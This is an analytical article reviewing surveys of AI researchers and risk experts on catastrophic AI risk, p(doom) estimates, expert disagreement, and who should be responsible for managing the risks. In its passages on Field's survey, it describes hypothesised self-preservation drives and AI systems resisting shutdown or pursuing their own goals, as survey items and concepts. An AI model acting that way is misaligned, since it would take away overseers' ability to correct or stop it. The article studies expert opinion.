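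### A greatest worry is not the only worry

The same respondents could also choose several items from a list of possible negative effects. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 77% chose misinformation and fake news, 65% the use of personal data without consent, and 59% cybercrime. In the open question, only 8.8% mentioned misinformation and 4.0% mentioned privacy.

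The survey shows only that few AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. It doesn't show that the rest are unconcerned about it, just as the 8.8% figure for misinformation doesn't mean that over 90% are unconcerned about misinformation. Karanam goes further than this by asking in the title whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat of AI and answering that the survey "suggests not". Karanam does add that 3% is not the full story, because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI.

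### Why 3% and 5% can both be true

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. It may seem strange that only about 3% of the UCL answers mentioned existential risk. But the 3% is a share of people, while the 5% is a probability that one person in the middle of the group gave. Imagine 100 researchers who answer both questions like this:

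| Researchers | Chance of extinction or similar | Greatest worry |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | Misuse, jobs or hype |
| 20 | 5% | Misinformation or bias |
| 37 | 10% | Misuse or misinformation |
| 3 | 30% | Extinction |

The 100 researchers give a median probability of 5%, but only three of them name extinction as their greatest worry.

Leila is one of the 37 who say 10%. She thinks AI might end humanity one day, but she is almost certain that fake videos will mislead voters in her country's next election. When she has to name one worry in a survey, she names the fake videos, because she has already seen some and expects many more.

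People don't usually choose their greatest worry by multiplying each harm by its probability. They may give more weight to problems that are close, familiar or within their power to fix. So Leila might not name extinction, even though a 10% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 800 million deaths on average, which is far worse than a dishonest election.

AI researchers may also not mean their probabilities very literally. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% estimate inside an AI lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, though almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane or a drug. Grace, however, doubts that researchers who write 5% mean a tiny probability, because a person whose true guess was one in a million would probably round it to 0% or 1% (AI Impacts FAQ).

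Grace also says that AI researchers often seem to express more concern about other issues than about extinction. The UCL team found something similar, so the two teams may disagree more about what to ask researchers than about what researchers think.

### Should surveys ask for probabilities?

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction. They argue that such questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and don't let them describe risk in any other way. They also say the method reveals very little about how uncertain researchers are and how much their views differ.

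The first objection is strong, since knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting their effects on civilisation. The point about differences is less convincing, because AI Impacts published how many people gave at least 10%, which shows some of the disagreement that a median hides. Grace replies that governments have to guess about the future when they decide how strictly to regulate a technology, and that the stated guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

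The UCL team's question has its own weakness, because it doesn't measure how seriously people take their second or third worry. O'Donovan and colleagues still recommend that policymakers and researchers concentrate on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". That doesn't follow from the answers, because someone who worries most about fake videos might still want the government to spend more on preventing extinction if they think other people are already dealing with the videos.

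The team also concludes that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Yet 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The question didn't define AGI or specify a date, so some of the 51% may expect it in five years and others in a century.

Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than other researchers to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% versus 1%) and much less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting very powerful AI does not necessarily make people cautious.

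### Who should be responsible

Two thirds of respondents agreed that the creators of an AI system should be responsible for its effects on the world. The result surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, because developers of other technologies have often shifted responsibility to users.

The statement doesn't specify whether "the people who create AI systems" are individual engineers or the companies that employ them. Most respondents worked in universities, so many may have been assigning responsibility to someone else. The survey also asked them to agree or disagree with a single statement, a format that tends to attract agreement. Respondents didn't have to choose between developers, users and governments, so the two-thirds figure doesn't show whom they would hold most responsible.

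A majority also agreed that the technology industry has too much influence over AI research priorities. Most wanted advanced models to be open-source, though the team did not define the term. Respondents preferred government AI funding to go to healthcare and education, and were much less enthusiastic about military uses.

Researchers in companies were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But similar shares in every sector thought that most people do not understand those risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), the team's first report on the survey, adds that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning that researchers would rather consult people about how to use AI systems than about which ones to develop.

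Only a quarter of researchers thought companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available text or images. Among academics, 47% wanted companies to get the creator's explicit permission first, as did 43% of researchers in industry. Only 37% of the British public wanted this, but a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Excluding those answers, the public figure rises to about 49%, very close to that for academics.

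### How researchers compare with the public

The UCL team took some of its questions from British public surveys, including one the Office for National Statistics (ONS) carried out in 2023.

| Balance of AI's risks and benefits | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits greater | 54% | 14% |
| About equal | 33% | 43% |
| Risks greater | 9% | 28% |

O'Donovan and colleagues combine the first two rows and report that 87% of researchers and 57% of the public think the benefits at least match the risks. This makes the public look more positive than it is, since three quarters of the 57% chose the middle option. Researchers were almost four times as likely as the public to say the benefits are greater. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

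The two groups agreed much more about harms. The harms both chose most often were misinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public ranked worse customer service fourth, while researchers ranked less social interaction fourth. Both groups chose from the same list, which may explain some of the agreement. The ONS surveyed people in one country and the UCL team surveyed researchers in 92, but the team found no substantial differences between its British respondents and the rest on the main issues.

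Someone who expects AI's risks and benefits both to be enormous and someone who expects both to be trivial can also give the same answer, "about equal", when asked how the two compare. In a 2025 study summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard separated such people by using a statistical method to group 2,352 AI scientists with similar patterns of answers. They also compared the scientists with a sample of the public.

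| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists therefore saw both high risks and high benefits. This helps explain how researchers can be much more optimistic than the public and still want more safety research. Like the UCL survey, the study had a low response rate (8%), and it sampled scientists who had published papers.

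### Caution and speed

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran a smaller survey with 475 respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, while 23% chose pursuing AGI. But the two aims are compatible, and few people would say they wanted an unacceptable balance. So the result is better evidence that most respondents didn't see AGI as their field's main goal than that they considered safety urgent. In the same survey, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

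The UCL survey included a more direct question about speed. Four in ten respondents disagreed that AI "should be developed as quickly as possible", while 29% agreed. Tech Brew notes that they answered in the summer of 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Opinion may have changed since then.

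## Why experts disagree about catastrophic risk

AI researchers' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, known informally as p(doom), range from almost zero to near certainty. Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), suggests that many unworried researchers don't know the safety literature. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the survey as showing that experts disagree partly because their exposure to the main safety arguments differs. The survey's evidence for this explanation is weak, and other studies suggest that people who know the arguments well also disagree.

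### Who took part

Field emailed 1,090 people, probably in the summer of 2024, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS. Another 100 or so were PhD students in machine learning, and about 20 were Field's LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the study. To qualify, people needed a year of postgraduate experience in a machine-learning role or one peer-reviewed paper, so some of the "experts" were new to the field.

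Only 87 of the 111 respondents (78%) reached the final third of the survey, while 95% of respondents finished the 2023 survey by AI Impacts. The paper describes all 111 respondents as 66.3% academics, 16.3% industry professionals, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others, but those percentages can't come from 111 people. They fit 86 people exactly: 57 academics, 14 industry professionals, eight safety researchers and seven others. The safety researchers' average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from seven people.

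Field acknowledges that the sample is small, that the response rate is only an estimate, and that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. Field suggests that splitting respondents by job may reduce this bias, but it probably doesn't help much. If unworried academics ignored the email, the academics who answered would still be unusually worried.

### Tools and agents

Respondents first rated how well they knew four machine learning concepts and four AI safety concepts. They then rated nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The survey defined AGI as AI systems that are better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. None of the nine statements involved estimating the probability of catastrophe. Field based them on common objections,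 which he used the AI model Claude to extract from 42 interviews that Vael Gates had conducted with AI researchers.

The experts' answers formed two sets of beliefs. In the "controllable tool" view, future AIs will have no goals of their own, people can always turn them off if they behave badly, and talk of catastrophic risk is generally overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

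This analysis grouped statements rather than people, so it doesn't show that experts divide into two camps, although *The Economics of p(doom)* describes "two polarized camps". It linked two statements when their correlation was at least 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the answers rise together perfectly. Links of that strength can easily appear when opinion varies gradually between two extremes, with most people holding some beliefs from each set. The paper doesn't say how many respondents held either view.

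Views differed by profession, at least in this small sample. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 out of 5 for agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Safety researchers were also much more inclined to think that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI (3.57, against 2.40 for academics). But none of the eight safety researchers said humanity should never build AGI. Six chose "eventually, but not soon" and two chose "soon". Of all 86 respondents, 23% wanted AGI as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually and 7% never.

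### What the 78% and the 21% mean

According to the paper's abstract, 78% of the experts agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". The figure in the results section is 77%, and the table there uses "consider", which is weaker than "be concerned about".

The statement that 78% agreed with sets no threshold for "catastrophic" and doesn't say how concerned researchers should be. Since 43% also agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, as an engineer might think newspapers exaggerate the danger and still expect colleagues to test their systems for it. But the overlap means that not all of the 78% can be counted as finding the problem urgent, especially as 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. The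 clearest support for safety work is that only 17% agreed that it "often slows important progress and wastes time".

The abstract's other headline figure, that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, is wrong. 21% is the share who said they knew the concept "well" or "a fair amount". Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals can lead a system to seek the same means. For example, a system built to cure a disease and one built to maximise a company's profits would both do better with more money and computing power, and neither could finish its task if someone switched it off.

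| Safety concept | Knew it well or a fair amount | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 8% | 77% |

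At least 37% had heard of instrumental convergence, since that many knew at least a little about it. The true share is probably higher, because the other 63% includes people who recognised only the name.

Familiarity with alignment may have grown quickly. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, most of the people Gates interviewed around 2022 hadn't heard of it, although they had published at NeurIPS or ICML. About two years later, two thirds of Field's respondents knew at least a little about it.

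Respondents may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the textbook name for training a model to make as few errors as possible on example data, which many of them probably do for a living. 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs, a prediction closely related to instrumental convergence. Only 37% knew even a little about that term, so at least 14% of respondents accepted the prediction without knowing the term. Safety researchers' average agreement with the prediction was only slightly higher, at 3.71 compared with about 3.35 for academics and people in industry.

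### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field concludes that scepticism about AI safety "may stem more from unfamiliarity" with the literature than from disagreement with its premises. These are the correlations behind that conclusion:

| Statement | Alignment problem | Scalable oversight | Instrumental convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.19 |
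| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | −0.10 | −0.21 | −0.23 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | −0.12 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

A negative correlation means that people who knew the concept better were less likely to agree. The paper calls the relationship strong, but squaring the largest correlation, −0.30, shows that familiarity accounts for only 9% of the variation in answers. For the statement about whether researchers should be concerned, which is the most direct measure of concern, it accounts for less than 1%.

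Chance could explain several of the other figures. The statistics in the paper's appendix imply that about 80 people answered each pair of questions, and with 80 people a correlation below about 0.22 isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. The paper still marks some smaller correlations as significant, perhaps because it counted each person's answers before and after the reading exercise separately.

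Even a solid correlation between familiarity and concern would not show what causes it. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may read the safety literature. Or familiarity with the vocabulary may mainly reflect membership in the community that invented it. The survey measured familiarity and concern at the same time, so its correlations can't establish which explanation is right.

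#### If knowledge raises concern

One part of the survey could test this directly. Each respondent read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software pioneer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, which served as a baseline, was a WIRED article about AI misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

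Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four passages had similar effects. With about 22 readers per passage, only a large effect would have been detectable. Readers also learn much less from five minutes with an excerpt than from studying the literature. Still, if low concern came mainly from unfamiliarity with the arguments, one might expect reading them for the first time to raise concern more. Some respondents understood their passage and rejected it, including one who complained that its author extrapolated "naively from a graph".

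Other studies have found larger effects. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 51% of the researchers who answered a follow-up to Gates's interviews said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. In a draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers, 24 of the 58 people asked said they had changed their mind about something, but the interviewer tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to say yes. Those who changed their mind also did not necessarily become more worried.

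*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the talk, and Kestin moderated. Eighty-nine people answered both before and after it. Of those who had heard only a little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts on the arguments, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

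An hour of argument can change newcomers' views, at least for an evening and in a room where they may have felt some pressure to agree. But before the talk, people who knew the subject well gave risk estimates no higher than those of people who didn't. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge steadily raises concern, although everyone there had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Grace's 2023 survey of researchers, those who had thought little about the subject also gave the same median risk as respondents overall.

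#### If concern comes first

People who apply for AI safety fellowships are usually worried about AI already, and they learn terms like "scalable oversight" during the fellowship. Most of the safety researchers in the survey came from such a fellowship, so recruitment alone could have produced part of the correlation between knowing these terms and worrying about AI.

Of the roughly 20 people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% (about three people) agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. The seven safety researchers averaged 1.29 out of 5 on this statement, so none of them can have agreed. If all seven were among the 20, then about three of the other 13 agreed, or 23%. With so few people, the gap between 23% and 41% could easily be chance.

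A researcher would need to follow the same people for several years to see whether they start worrying before or after they start reading.

#### If the vocabulary marks a community

Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced coherent extrapolated volition in 2004 at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and for years few people outside a small circle discussed it. Knowing such a term may reflect whose blogs someone reads more than what they understand. The correlations fit this explanation quite well. Familiarity with the alignment problem, the best known and most basic of the ideas, was almost uncorrelated with people's beliefs, while familiarity with the more specialised terms was modestly correlated with them. But the same pattern would appear if deeper study of alignment changes people's minds and a passing acquaintance with it doesn't. A survey that described each idea in plain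 words without naming it could help separate the two explanations.

People who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly advanced statistical tool used in machine learning, were more likely to agree that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. The correlation was 0.28, nearly as large as any in the table. A sceptic could argue from this that worry comes from unfamiliarity with machine learning, with about as much evidence as Field has for the opposite claim.

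### Experts who know the arguments

Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. Both have argued about the subject in public for years, so both must be familiar with it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break the arguments of these two and other guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, then compared their reasoning. LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed about what AI can do now and that human extinction would be unacceptable, but disagreed about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure.

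Opponents in the podcast's debates on AI risk rarely disagreed about current facts. Their disagreements about existential risk were mostly about forecasts and causal relationships. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of the field, but Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months, and their views still converged little.

Experts may also disagree because of a general attitude. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, a post by a writer who is worried about the risk, argues that most machine-learning researchers assume things turn out fine by default, rather than firmly believing that AGI will go well, and see no need to change course until the evidence is overwhelming. Someone could still hold that assumption after reading the entire safety literature.

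In 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found the same kind of division among people close to the subject. They recruited many of the interviewees through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or related topics. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading AI companies that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. The interviewees also disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response if a developer crossed them, but almost all wanted AI companies to be more transparent.

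## A panel of 272 experts on which risks come first and who should act

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study, run in late 2025, of 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. Participants could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They rated dangerous AI capabilities and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe risks, and held AI developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them.

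### How the study worked

In September 2025, each expert rated a set of risks and could add written reasons. In October, the researchers showed the experts charts of the group's ratings and the anonymous comments, then let them revise their answers. The researchers repeated this in a third round in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

Anonymity matters because people may otherwise defer to a famous colleague. The rounds can also clear up misunderstandings and bring in facts that some people had missed. One expert first rated schools "minimally vulnerable" to the risks of many AI agents interacting, then read the comments and changed this to "highly vulnerable". Others read the feedback and kept their minority views. But experts may move towards the group just to fit in. In later rounds, the researchers filled in people's earlier answers, which saved time but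 made it easy to leave them unchanged. The paper doesn't show how far the ratings moved between rounds, so it's hard to tell how much the exchange of reasons affected them.

Panelists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk, so the panel represents people who work on AI risk rather than AI researchers in general. The team invited 826 people from its own list and from participants' suggestions, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 or so apparently came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks, for which there is no response rate.

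*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project by largely the same team, sorted the risks in dozens of existing frameworks into the 24 categories used in the survey. These include discrimination, fraud and AI systems pursuing their own goals. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about. The number claiming expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

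For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
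| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

If an expert gave 20 points to "minor", 40 to "substantial", 20 to "severe" and 20 to "catastrophic", the mean severity would be 3.4.

Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address those risks. The researchers deliberately didn't specify these efforts, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary standards and another a strict licensing law.

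### The most severe risks

These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
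| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own goals. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to attack others. The two overlap, since an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could fall under either. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries racing to release AI systems before they are safe.

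The order of the five means very little, because their mean severities differ by only 0.05 points. False information had a much lower chance of catastrophe, but it made the list because experts expected it to do a lot of harm at the middle severity levels. AI systems pursuing their own goals did not make the list, despite a roughly 17% chance of catastrophe. A government that mainly wants to prevent the worst outcomes would therefore choose slightly different priorities from one that wants to reduce overall harm.

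Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the three listed at 11% or 12% in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 stayed at 5% or more.

Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities fell the most, each by about ten percentage points. One expert thought a little coordination would be enough to ease the race between companies. Developers could, for example, set up a jointly owned insurance company and police one another through it. The experts were less hopeful about power centralisation, because the companies developing AI are often best placed to profit from it.

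These falls may not show where effort would achieve the most. Saeri and colleagues warn that a risk with a higher starting figure has more room to fall, and they didn't ask what any measure would cost or whether it would work. The figure for environmental harm is especially uncertain, since only 34 experts said they knew the subject.

### What a 21% chance of catastrophe means

The 21.5% figure is the average probability of catastrophe that experts gave. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) wrongly presents it as the share of scientists, one in five, who think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. If 96 of 120 experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other 24 gave 67.5%, the mean would be 21.5%, even though four out of five experts gave less than half that figure. The real answers may be less lopsided, but the researchers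 report that experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophe was.

The article's summary also mentions a million deaths but leaves out the $100 billion loss. This changes the meaning a lot, because $100 billion is a far lower threshold. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole were flourishing. Other panellists argued that AI-assisted scams and cyberattacks had already passed the threshold. They took the threshold to be $20 billion a year, apparently because that adds up to $100 billion over five years. The scale didn't specify whether to add up losses in this way or whether to count only losses that would not have happened without AI.

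The 21.0% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks could include an engineered pandemic, a continent-wide power cut and five years of expensive but survivable hacking. The published figures don't separate these outcomes, so the result can't be read as a 21% chance of a million deaths.

The choice of experts probably raised the figures too. People who nominate themselves for a study of AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and they rated the severity only of risks in their own field, where they may worry most. Because different groups rated different risks, the ranking is also less reliable. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge all this and note that subject experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records. In earlier forecasting tournaments, the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%, though these were for a much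 worse catastrophe, with 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but this is weak support because 20% and 2% would count as consistent by that standard.

Adding or multiplying the 18 probabilities doesn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the same event could belong to several categories and a race between companies could make many of the other risks worse at once.

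The paper argues that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and the guidelines it cites include one for dams. But a dam failure is a single physical event, and engineers can study past failures, while the panel's percentages are averages of personal judgements about many kinds of harm. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, makes a more modest claim, quoted in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. He says the team is reporting what experts think deserves attention now, not predicting that these harms will definitely happen. The evidence supports that claim well. Even if the true chance of a million deaths were a tenth of the panel's figure for catastrophe, or about 2%, it would still justify a great deal of safety work.

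#### Panellists as co-authors

The paper has 188 authors, but only the five in the core research team designed the study and analysed the anonymous answers. Many of the other 183 were panellists, so up to two thirds of the panel may be co-authors of conclusions drawn from their own answers. Co-authorship is a reasonable reward for completing three long rounds, but it may have attracted people who already wanted to support a warning about AI. The long author list also doesn't show that 183 independent readers checked the results.

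The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and two of the authors work there. The researchers say the bank did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. Two people would probably have had little effect on the ratings of a 272-person panel.

### Who should deal with the risks

Experts also rated how responsible each of seven groups is for addressing each risk, from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). The researchers defined responsibility as having three parts:

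- **Obligation:** how far the group should lead efforts to address the risk
- **Capability:** how far it has the specialised skills and resources to do so
- **Causal influence:** how far it causes or contributes to the harm

Developers of general-purpose AI had median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) had the same for most of them. People affected by AI who may not use it themselves, such as job applicants screened by an AI system, had medians of only 2 to 3. Yet the experts judged these people and AI users to be the most vulnerable, with medians of 4 to 5 for nearly every risk. One expert argued that affected people have neither the power nor the opportunity to reduce the risks, so making them responsible would let others avoid responsibility.

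In TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*, Andrew Gamino-Cheong, a panellist and co-author who co-founded an AI governance software company, called this imbalance one of the study's most striking conclusions. Such an imbalance is quite normal, since airline passengers are more vulnerable to a crash than the engineers who design the aircraft but aren't expected to inspect the engines. Saeri and colleagues make the same comparison and argue that AI lacks the strict standards, enforcement and liability rules that protect people in other dangerous industries.

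A single rating that covers duty, ability to act and contribution to the risk is hard to interpret. An expert could give a regulator and a developer both a 5 for different reasons. The regulator may have a clear duty to prevent AI-designed viruses but no staff who can change how a model behaves. The developer has the staff, and its model may be part of the cause.

Most panellists also assigned the work to groups they did not belong to. Of the 227 who reported where they worked, nine were at leading AI companies and 12 were in government. Similarly, the academics who made up most of the UCL survey's respondents held AI's creators responsible for its effects.

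### Developers first or governments first

The experts' written comments give reasons for starting with each group.

The main argument for having developers act is that everything else depends on their decisions. They choose a model's training data, design and default settings, and a single model may later help with fraud, propaganda and cyberattacks. A safeguard in the model can reduce all of these at once, while a hospital or bank that buys the model can protect only its own patients or customers. One expert compared developers to social media platforms, calling the platforms "the best point of intervention" even though individuals choose to share false stories. Another thought that developers of specialised biology models are uniquely able to keep those models from helping to create weapons.

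The experts who emphasised the role of governments argued that only governments can make rules that bind every company. A developer that delays a model for safety tests bears the cost and may lose customers to a less careful rival, while everybody shares the benefit. A government can require the same tests of all developers, and governments acting together can slow a race between countries. One panellist held governments responsible "even more than private companies", because protecting the public ultimately falls to them.

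Critics of each view also made good points. One expert said that holding governments responsible for AI fraud is like holding judges responsible for crime, since the job of both is to hold others accountable. Another said that general-purpose AI would lose its usefulness if developers had to prevent every misuse, just as a knife-maker who had to prevent every stabbing would end up selling blunt knives. A third argued that chatbot developers shouldn't have to look after call-centre workers who lose their jobs, because solar panel manufacturers don't have to look after unemployed coal miners.

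Some experts think deployers, the organisations that put AI into their products or use it internally, should act first. This is fairly convincing for privacy. A clinic that uses an AI note-taker decides which patient records to upload, how long to keep them and what to promise patients, and the model's developer may know none of this.

Most of these arguments are compatible. Developers have the technical ability to make models safer and governments have the authority to require it, so a law that requires safety tests needs both. Who should act also depends on the risk. Better safeguards in a model could make it less useful to hackers, but they would do little about unemployment or the concentration of wealth, which require changes in labour and competition policy.

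The ratings can't show which group the panel would put first, because experts rated each group separately and could give several the top score. The questionnaire also didn't ask which policies they wanted. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's online summary, still lists three policy implications that "experts point to": stronger controls, rules with enforcement, and international coordination. Many panellists probably support these, since so many signed the paper, but the recommendations come from the paper's argument, and the panel didn't vote on them.

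### Agreement about actors, scatter about risks

The researchers counted a responsibility or vulnerability rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and enough were exactly on it. The paper's methods section sets this second threshold at more than 60%, but a supplementary file puts it at 50%. Suppose 100 experts rate developers' responsibility for a risk, and 55 choose 5, 37 choose 4 and eight choose something lower. The median is 5 and 92 answers are within one point of it, so the rating is a consensus under the 50% threshold but not under the 60% one.

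By this rule, the experts reached a consensus for most risks that developers are highly responsible. They generally agreed more at the ends of the scale than in the middle. When the median vulnerability rating was 5, they reached a consensus 81% of the time, compared with 14% when it was 3. Part of that difference is arithmetic, because a median of 5 means that at least about half the experts chose 5, which almost guarantees the majority on the median that the rule requires.

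The rule did not apply to the severity estimates, so the chances of catastrophe are not a consensus in this sense. When experts had to choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most, their answers were widely scattered:

| Risk | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
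| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Only just over a quarter of the experts put the most popular choice in their top three. That is about twice the 12.5% expected for each risk if everyone had picked three at random.

The long list of overlapping categories probably makes the experts look more divided than they are. Someone worried about AI-designed viruses could choose "weapons and cyberattacks", "dangerous capabilities" or both. Between 26.8% and 48.4% of experts chose one or both of these, and up to 43.7% chose disinformation or the loss of a shared sense of reality. Even if such categories had been merged, though, probably none would have reached a majority.

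Experts may also answer differently when a question extends beyond their own field. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among top concerns but only 20th for severity. All the experts could choose it as a concern, but only those who said they knew the subject rated its severity.

### Whom researchers trusted in 2019

Holding an organisation responsible is different from trusting it. A parent may hold a toy company responsible for a dangerous toy because the company has proved untrustworthy. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of machine-learning researchers conducted in September and October 2019. The survey asked them to suppose that various organisations could strongly shape advanced AI, and to rate how much they trusted each to do so in the public's best interests, from 0 ("no trust at all") to 3 ("a great deal of trust").

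| Organisation | Mean trust |
|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 |
| An intergovernmental AI research body, similar to CERN | 2.08 |
| European Union | 1.98 |
| United Nations | 1.74 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 |
| Google | 1.35 |
| US government | 0.94 |
| US military | 0.73 |
| Facebook | 0.58 |
| Chinese government | 0.38 |

Each researcher rated five organisations chosen at random, so most of these averages come from 100 to 130 people. The figure for the US military comes from 56, all working in the United States. In a similar survey in 2018, the American public rated the US military 1.56, more than twice the researchers' figure.

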